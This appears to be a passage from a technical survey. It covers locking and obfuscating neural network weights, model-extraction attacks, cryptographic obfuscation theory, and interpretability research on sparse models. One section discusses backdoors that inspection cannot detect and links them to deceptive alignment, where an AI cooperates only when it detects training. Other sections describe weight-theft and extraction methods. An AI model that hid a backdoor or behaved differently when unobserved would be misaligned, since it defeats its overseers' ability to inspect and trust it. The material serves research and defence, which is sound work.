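LLA stores its key in tamper-resistant hardware, never in the model file. The key controls a switching network, similar to Full-Lock's, at the output of the accelerator's matrix multiplier. Each group of 16 neurons needs 56 switches with one key bit each, so locking 256 neurons takes 896 key bits and locking 8,192 takes 28,672. With 7,168 key bits, LLA adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

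Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models from the Minitron family, with about four or eight billion weights each. Unlocked, the models scored between 55% and 65% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Li and colleagues report that random wrong keys made all four models unusable in every configuration, whereas HPNN's sign flips reduced performance only slightly in most configurations.

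### How well LLA has been tested

To attack LLA, Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust a grid of numbers for each group of neurons. Each number is the attacker's confidence that a value belongs in a certain position, and at the end the attack picks the largest number in each column. They gave each attack two hours on one graphics card and reported the best of three attempts.

The attack put at most 86% of neurons back in their original places when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. These figures don't measure how well the models worked afterwards, which varied between them. Random guessing would put back about one neuron in 16, or 6%, so the attack could do much better than chance even at the longest key length.

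Longer keys clearly help against this attack. But HPNN's designers had evidence that retraining wasn't worthwhile, and the 2024 attack found the key without retraining anything. LLA's designers tested gradient descent and a genetic algorithm, which makes new keys from the best ones so far and did worse than gradient descent. They dismissed other attacks by argument, saying, for example, that the protected layer is too wide for the nudging method. Designers defended circuit locks the same way before 2015, by answering each known attack. Two hours on one card is also very little computing time for stealing a valuable model. Full-Lock had withstood far longer attacks before someone found a better way to write the problem.

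In LLA's experiments, the lock's security depended heavily on the details of its design. When Li and colleagues kept the rotation but flipped signs instead of shuffling, gradient descent recovered every key bit on one of the models under several settings.

They also acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could skip the key and train a replacement for the whole protected block to imitate a working model. In Minitron 8B, the locked feed-forward module has about 134 million weights, less than 2% of the model, and the attacker already has the rest. They leave this removal attack to future work.

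### Scrambled weights and trusted hardware

Another defence uses a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that the device's owner can't see into. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that running a whole language model inside one takes 112 times as long as normal, compared with about 1.5 times for its own scheme. Schemes like this scramble the weights, do the multiplication on an ordinary graphics processor, and unscramble the results inside the trusted environment. The unscrambling has to take much less computation than the multiplication, so designers can only use simple scrambles.

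Many schemes reorder and rescale the columns of a weight matrix. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed why this fails for a model adapted from a public one. Suppose the public model has the weight columns (3, 4) and (−1, 2), and further training changes the first to (3.1, 4). The device releases the reordered and rescaled columns (−3, 6) and (1.55, 2). Because (1.55, 2) points in almost exactly the same direction as (3, 4), the attacker can tell that it was the first column. Five widely used schemes had this weakness.

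LLA may have the same weakness. Its secret is also an ordering, and the published tests don't include a comparison with a public model. If an owner locked an adapted version of a public model, an attacker could apply the rotation, which isn't secret, to the public weights and look for matching rows in the locked model. That should reveal the ordering without any queries.

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, that adds a different multiple of one secret direction to every column. They argued that undoing it amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that this argument is backwards. Wang and colleagues had rewritten their problem to look like Learning with Errors, but they needed to show that anyone who can solve their problem can also solve Learning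 with Errors. Because every column contains the same secret direction, standard linear algebra can find and remove it. Across six combinations of model and task, this attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns to the public model's without querying the protected model.

Xiong and colleagues designed LoRO to fix weaknesses in earlier schemes, but it lasted no longer than they did. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that seven published schemes, including LoRO and ArrowCloak, combine four simple operations. Their attack, Collapse, broke all five schemes they tried. The stolen models averaged between 90.3% and 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for a thief given the real weights and 62.5% for one who started from the public model. Collapse needs the public model, some labelled data and, if the scheme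 changes its key, several differently scrambled copies of the same weights.

Zhou and colleagues then added operations that mix columns together, and Collapse did no better than starting from the public model. They say that they tried only the existing attack and did not adapt it to the new defence. Strong logic locking began similarly, as a fix for an attack that its designers had just published.

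Schemes with stronger security guarantees seem to run more slowly. *Amulet* (2025) offers a proof that its scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals, but it takes up to 4.8 times as long as unprotected computation. Wang, Guan and colleagues say in *SLIM* that existing schemes are either slow or insecure.

### Copying a network from its answers

All these defences assume that a thief needs the weights. But an attacker can work out some networks' weights from their outputs, just as some Boolean functions can be learned from theirs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats this as a code-breaking problem, with the weights as the key. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are not designed to resist such an attack.

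The attacker looks for points where the output bends. For example, suppose a network has one neuron and computes 3 × ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂). At *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, the output is 0. Raising *x*₁ by 0.01 gives 0.06, and lowering it gives 0. Raising *x*₂ by 0.01 gives 0, and lowering it gives 0.03. The first weight is therefore twice as large as the second and has the opposite sign. In a larger network, the attacker adds the outputs on either side of the bend and subtracts twice the output at the bend, which cancels the contributions of neurons that aren't bending there. After recovering one layer, the attacker removes its effect and starts on the next.

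The attacker can't tell whether the neuron's weights are 2 and −1 or 4 and −2, because halving a later multiplier would cancel the doubling. As with circuits, the attacker only needs a network that gives the same output as the original on every input.

An attacker who can see a locked network's weights needs far fewer queries. Li and colleagues needed 444 to unlock a small network whose weights they could see. They wrote in 2024 that the best extraction attack, which works without the weights, needed more than two million queries to partly reconstruct a network with under 1,000 neurons.

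Extraction attacks now work on more kinds of network. Most had assumed that the attacker knew the number of layers and neurons. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this requirement for ReLU networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. They guess the size of a layer and increase it by one each time. If the guess is too high, the weights they recover for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron. Their attack needs the network's raw numerical output, but *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deals with networks that return only a label. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. In November 2026, *Breaking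 TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* presented an attack on the first defence designed against this kind of extraction.

Attackers have so far extracted only parts of language models. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) notes that in 2024 Carlini and others extracted the output layer of commercial models through their public interfaces. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks one feed-forward module from the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, in isolation. LLA locks a module of this general kind, but an attacker sees the module's output only after many later blocks have transformed it.

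### What a key holder sees

On many devices, a thief needs none of these attacks. *Tessera* (2026) reports reading every weight of three small networks from the memory of an Nvidia Jetson, a computer for robots and cameras, without exploiting any flaw. A good lock would make such a copy useless to the thief.

But a lock protects the weights only from people without the key. The owner of an LLA-locked model can reverse the shuffle at any time, and so can a thief who recovers the key. Either of them then has the original network, which is no harder to understand than it was before locking.

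## Could a neural network with visible weights resist interpretation?

Unlike a key-locked network, whose key is hidden from a thief, an ordinary network with visible weights has no hidden parts. Anyone who has the weights can run it on any input and record the value of every neuron, as often as they like. Even the strongest attacker in Shamsi and colleagues' scheme, who can probe a working chip's internal wires, usually has less access. They note that randomising the whole computation wouldn't stop such an attacker, who could probe the source of the randomness.

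Someone who holds a network's weights already has the function it computes, so they don't need to recover it. They lack an explanation of what the network's parts do, and getting one is the one attacker's goal that locking researchers never formalised. Interpretability researchers try to provide this explanation by working out how a trained network computes its outputs from its weights and internal activity. Cryptographers have long studied a similar question about software, which is whether a program's workings can stay hidden when anyone may run and read it.

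### The black-box ideal

Program obfuscation rewrites a program or circuit to hide how it works without changing what it computes. A company could use it to sell software without revealing the secret algorithm inside. Unlike a locked circuit, an obfuscated program works without a key.

In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, set out what an ideal obfuscator would do. It turns a circuit *C* into a new circuit *O*(*C*) that meets three conditions:

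1. *O*(*C*) computes the same function as *C*.
2. *O*(*C*) is at most polynomially larger than *C*.
3. Anything an efficient attacker can work out from *O*(*C*), an efficient simulator could work out just by querying *C*.

The third condition is the "virtual black box" property. Suppose the attacker *A* answers a yes-or-no question about the circuit, such as whether it contains a multiplier. For every such *A* there must be a simulator *S*, which sees only inputs and outputs, such that the difference

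|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S* with queries to *C* = 1]|

shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the size of *C*. If a neural network met this condition, interpretability research on it would be pointless, because looking inside would never reveal more than asking it questions.

### Why no obfuscator can reach the ideal

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can hide, for every program, everything except what queries to the program would reveal. Someone who has a program's code, however scrambled, can feed that code to another program, which isn't possible with queries alone.

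The proof starts with two programs built around two secret random strings, α and β, each *k* bits long:

- *C* outputs β if its input is α, and all zeros otherwise.
- *D* takes a program as its input and runs it on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

An attacker with obfuscated copies of *C* and *D* can run *D* on *C* and get a 1. If someone swaps *C* for a program that always outputs zeros, the result is 0. The attacker can therefore always tell the two cases apart without learning α or β.

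A simulator that can only send queries has to guess α, because *C* is a point function, like the comparator in SARLock, and matches the all-zeros program on every other input. With *k* = 128, 10^18 queries have about a 3 in 10^21 chance of including α. Querying *D* is no more likely to work, because the simulator would have to submit a program that outputs β on α.

The rest of the proof merges *C* and *D* into a single program and then extends the argument to circuits. This extension needs an extra construction based on one-way functions, because a circuit's input is too short to hold a description of the circuit itself. The result is a family of circuits that no rewriting can protect, even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time. An attacker can quickly reconstruct the original source code from any equivalent circuit, but can't learn even one particular bit of it from queries alone.

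Barak and colleagues extended the theorem to obfuscators that only approximately preserve the function. They also extended it to shallow circuits made of threshold gates, assuming that a problem such as factoring is hard. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level, so it is a simple neuron. Under that assumption, some shallow neural networks therefore contain a secret that anyone with the weights can extract, however the developer rewrites the network.

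Barak and colleagues concede that their example is contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that a typical program leaks anything. Some functions meet the ideal trivially, including those that no lock can hide because queries alone are enough to learn them exactly. The obfuscator can learn such a function from queries and publish the result, which contains nothing that the queries didn't already reveal.

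### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, that their theorem doesn't rule out. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient attacker should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* computes the same function as (*a* OR *c*) AND (*b* OR *c*). The first takes two gates and the second takes three, so the designer adds a redundant gate to the first to make them the same size. After obfuscation, an efficient attacker shouldn't be able to tell which version the designer started from.

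A truth table would achieve this perfectly, since both circuits have the same one, but it is far too long for most circuits. In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) describe the goal as a "pseudocanonical form", which is short enough to compute and looks the same to every efficient observer whichever circuit it was made from.

This definition doesn't guarantee that any particular fact about a program stays hidden. But *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a proof that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is also a "best-possible" one, which means that its output reveals no more than any other equivalent program of similar size.

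Building one took a long time. Programmers' own tricks have a poor record: at a 2021 contest, entrants submitted 97 obfuscated programs, and attackers broke all of them before it ended. The first mathematical candidate appeared in 2013, and cycles of attacks and repairs followed, much as they had with locks. Jain, Lin and Sahai then found a construction whose security rests on problems that others had studied for years. Their first version, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), needed four assumptions, and they later reduced these to three:

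- Linear equations modulo a prime look random to anyone who doesn't know the solution, if a small share of them contain errors.
- Some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- In certain groups built from elliptic curves, nobody can efficiently tell a particular product from a random element.

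A quantum computer would break the third assumption and therefore the construction. If its assumptions hold, the proof covers every efficient attack, including attacks nobody has thought of. The arguments for most of the circuit locks covered only a list of known attacks.

### What obfuscation costs

The obfuscated program is enormous. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one early line of constructions turned a formula of size *s* into a program whose size grew as *s*^10.92, and later work cut this to *s*^5. Ignoring constant factors, a formula with 1,000 gates would become a program of size about 6 × 10^32 by the first method and 10^15 by the second. A more recent method produces a program whose size grows almost in proportion to the circuit's, provided that a short proof of equivalence exists.

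*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) still describes obfuscation as "far from practical". Many constructions start from functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn one function of some encrypted data and nothing else. Turning this into an obfuscator used to require running the encryption algorithm inside itself once for every input bit. Suegami and colleagues replaced this step with matrix multiplication, which they estimate is at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster. The original decryption step remains and takes up nearly all of the running time. Their scheme also relies on a new assumption, of a kind that attackers have often broken in this field.

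Current goals for obfuscation are still small. PSE, a privacy research group supported by the Ethereum Foundation, aimed in its 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, to obfuscate a program with 64 input bits by the third quarter of that year. PSE calls this the first practical obfuscation "beyond lookup-table scale". For a program with 20 input bits, a developer could publish a table listing the output for each of the roughly one million possible inputs.

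### What follows for networks

These results apply to neural networks because a network running on a digital computer is a circuit. Any circuit can also be written as a neural network. If *a* and *b* are bits, a neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is an AND gate, and 1 − *a* is a NOT gate. A developer could therefore obfuscate a network's circuit and write the result as another network. If the three assumptions hold, an efficient analyst who could see all the new network's weights still couldn't tell whether it was made from the original network or from another network of the same size that computes the same function.

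An obfuscated neural network large enough to be useful would be too big to build. Even a small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input bits, compared with 64 in the roadmap. A network with a million weights carries out at least a million multiplications, each of which takes hundreds of gates even with 8-bit numbers, for a total of about 10^8 gates. If obfuscation raised the number of gates to the fifth power, the obfuscated network would have 10^40.

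Obfuscation also hides only how the network works. Anyone can still run it and study its behaviour, which may be enough for many purposes, but not when the behaviour that matters appears only on rare inputs.

### A game about hidden triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study that case. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a rare input, called the trigger. Their work makes one part of the identification goal precise by asking whether a defender who can read the whole model can recognise the trigger when it arrives. The game has four steps:

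1. The attacker picks an original function *f* from some class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A referee draws a trigger *x*\* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

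The attacker knows the defender's strategy. A class of functions is defendable if some strategy nearly always wins anyway.

One example is the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. The attacker picks *f*, which outputs 1 at some input *z*, and the referee then draws *x*\*. Unless *x*\* is *z*, the only function in the class that differs from *f* on *x*\* is the one that outputs 1 there. So the defender runs the model on the input supplied with it and raises the alarm if the output is 1.

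The order of the steps is essential because an attacker who saw *x*\* first could choose an *f* with its 1 at *x*\* and an *f*\* with its 1 somewhere else. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would see a function with a single 1 and an unrelated input, and could only guess. Christiano and colleagues give the defender a specific input to judge because a 2022 result shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can have a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone will find.

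### When the defender can win

A defender with unlimited computing time can check an input by learning a new function from the suspect model's outputs on random inputs. *f*\* differs from *f* on few of those random inputs, so the new function should predict what *f* would have output on the input being checked. If the suspect model's output differs from that prediction, the defender suspects a backdoor. To guard against unlucky samples, the defender repeats this with new random inputs and takes a majority vote.

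How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The class of functions that output 1 on a single input has VC dimension 1, because no function in it outputs 1 on two inputs. For a class of VC dimension *d*, the defender's best achievable probability of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times *d*ε. With *d* = 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the defender in the proof draws about 200,000 inputs per vote and wins about 98.5% of the time.

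That strategy can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use it instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, assuming that every program can consult a shared random function. Their example is a class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no valid *f*\* to choose, even though no efficient algorithm can learn the functions.

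Decision trees have a much faster defence, at least when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the tests on the way to the leaf, the end point that gives the output, and raises the alarm if there are too many. Suppose both trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 1 in 2^60. If the trigger reaches its leaf after *d*₁ tests in the original tree and *d*₂ tests in the altered one, the trees disagree on at least one in 2^(*d*₁ + *d*₂) inputs. So *d*₁ + *d*₂ must be at least 60, and one of the two paths must have at least 30 tests. Fewer than one in a million inputs take a path that long through the original tree, so a long path almost certainly belongs to the altered tree.

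General circuits are at the other extreme: if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than flipping a coin, even if the attacker changes the output on only one input. With unlimited time, the defender would win almost every game. In the proof, the attacker obfuscates a function whose outputs look random, with one output changed. The defender can read the whole program and knows which input to check, but can't tell whether the output there is the original one.

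### Looking at the mechanism

The defence for decision trees relies only on how the model reached one output, without comparing the model with anything else. Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence. The search for Anti-SAT's skewed wires used a similar clue, since a mechanism that matters on only a few inputs needs a signal that is almost always off.

The same kind of defense can fail for Boolean formulas, where it would check whether any gate receives a combination of values that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple AND on exactly one input, although each of its gates receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Writing the same formula differently exposes the rare signal, so a defender may have to rewrite a model before inspecting it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of small depth are efficiently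 defendable.

They study backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. In this comparison, *f* is a fully cooperative model and *x*\* is an input on which the trained model is uncooperative.

They acknowledge that the comparison is weakest on a key assumption, because the defences depend on a randomly drawn trigger and training does not guarantee one. Defences based on learning are also less reassuring, because a similar learning process would have produced the problem. A mechanistic defence might carry over better, but they know of few examples.

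A real developer has one advantage over the defender in the game, which is access to the training data and a record of the whole training process. This could matter because the proof for general circuits fails if the defender has the secret key used to construct the original function. Whether the data and the record would be enough to expose a trigger is an open question.

### Opacity that nobody designed

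Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation but could plausibly produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. To some extent it already does, since in most trained networks, without anyone intending it, a single neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which many features share the same neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether text is inside quotation marks. Suppose a network has two neurons but must represent three features, A, B and C. It can represent them as three directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each of the two neurons' values by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0.

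| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is active and weaker when two are. If features rarely occur together, the network gains a third feature with little loss of accuracy. But neuron 1 changes with all three features, so no single label fits it.

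Superposition arises because training rewards accuracy, and a network of a given size can do more when features share neurons. It involves no secret key. Chip design software similarly merges gates to save area, which sometimes hides part of a lock by accident. But a lock is added to a finished circuit, and attackers often find where it joins. Superposition has no such join, because it develops throughout the network during training.

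Researchers usually deal with superposition by looking for a larger set of directions in which only a few features are active at a time, then explaining the network in terms of those. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that this leaves out complicated computations that researchers only partly understand. An explanation may then reflect the chosen features as well as the network. These explanations can also be very large. One earlier method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections between them.

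### Training networks to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread one computation across many neurons.

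They measured the effect with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These parts, which they call circuits, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the model badly damaged performance on its task.

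One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

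A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten symbols but only 0.05 over 40. The model did fail on long lists, which is good evidence that the explanation is right, because nobody had observed these mistakes before the prediction. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

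*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In an ordinary network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The paper reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models used for comparison, which included the small language model Pythia-70m.

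Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones.

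They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They kept the ordinary model fixed and trained the sparse model along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on when to end a line with a colon, showed a weaker effect.

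Simple tasks, at least, don't require networks to be as opaque as ordinary ones are, and the choice of training method can reduce that opacity. The evidence comes from small models, and the researchers picked the three circuits they worked out by hand for their apparent simplicity. Even in sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several neurons. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

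### Automated interpretability and the SAT solver

Each of those three circuits took a researcher about a day to explain. Explaining a large model at that rate would take far too long, so much of the hope for interpretability rests on having AI systems do the work. The SAT solver is an encouraging precedent because it was a general-purpose tool, built for other purposes, that defeated most of the specialised defences of its day.

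There are good reasons to expect something similar with neural networks. General AI models also keep improving for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Trained networks, like ordinary circuits, are not designed to be hard to analyse, so worst-case results may have little relevance to them. AI agents can already do a related task on a small scale, as Efe and colleagues showed with netlists.

The biggest difference is how one checks the answer. The SAT attack has an exact goal, and it has provably reached that goal when the solver finds no further disagreement between keys. Efe and colleagues could likewise reject any rewrite that wasn't equivalent to the original netlist. Nobody has a comparable test for an explanation of a neural network. Gao and colleagues say that circuit size doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretable, and that their method of freezing neurons is an imperfect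 test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model. An AI system might produce a fluent explanation that is wrong, and a person would have trouble noticing.

The SAT attack also solves a much smaller problem than interpretation, since it only has to recover the key. A network with visible weights has no missing bits to recover, and unlocking a circuit doesn't require understanding what the circuit is for.

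Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability is held back by a lack of good basic units for describing a network's computations, and they hope that sparse circuits can provide some. The history of logic locking supports the view that description matters. For example, the SAT attack failed against Full-Lock until other researchers found a better way to describe its switching network to the solver. But no change of description has let a solver find the key of a well-designed cipher such as AES. If a developer ever managed to obfuscate a network with cryptography that strong, a better interpreter would probably not help. The solver's success against Full-Lock is a more hopeful precedent for networks that are opaque only because training made them efficient, especially where people can test an explanation by its predictions, as with the long lists.
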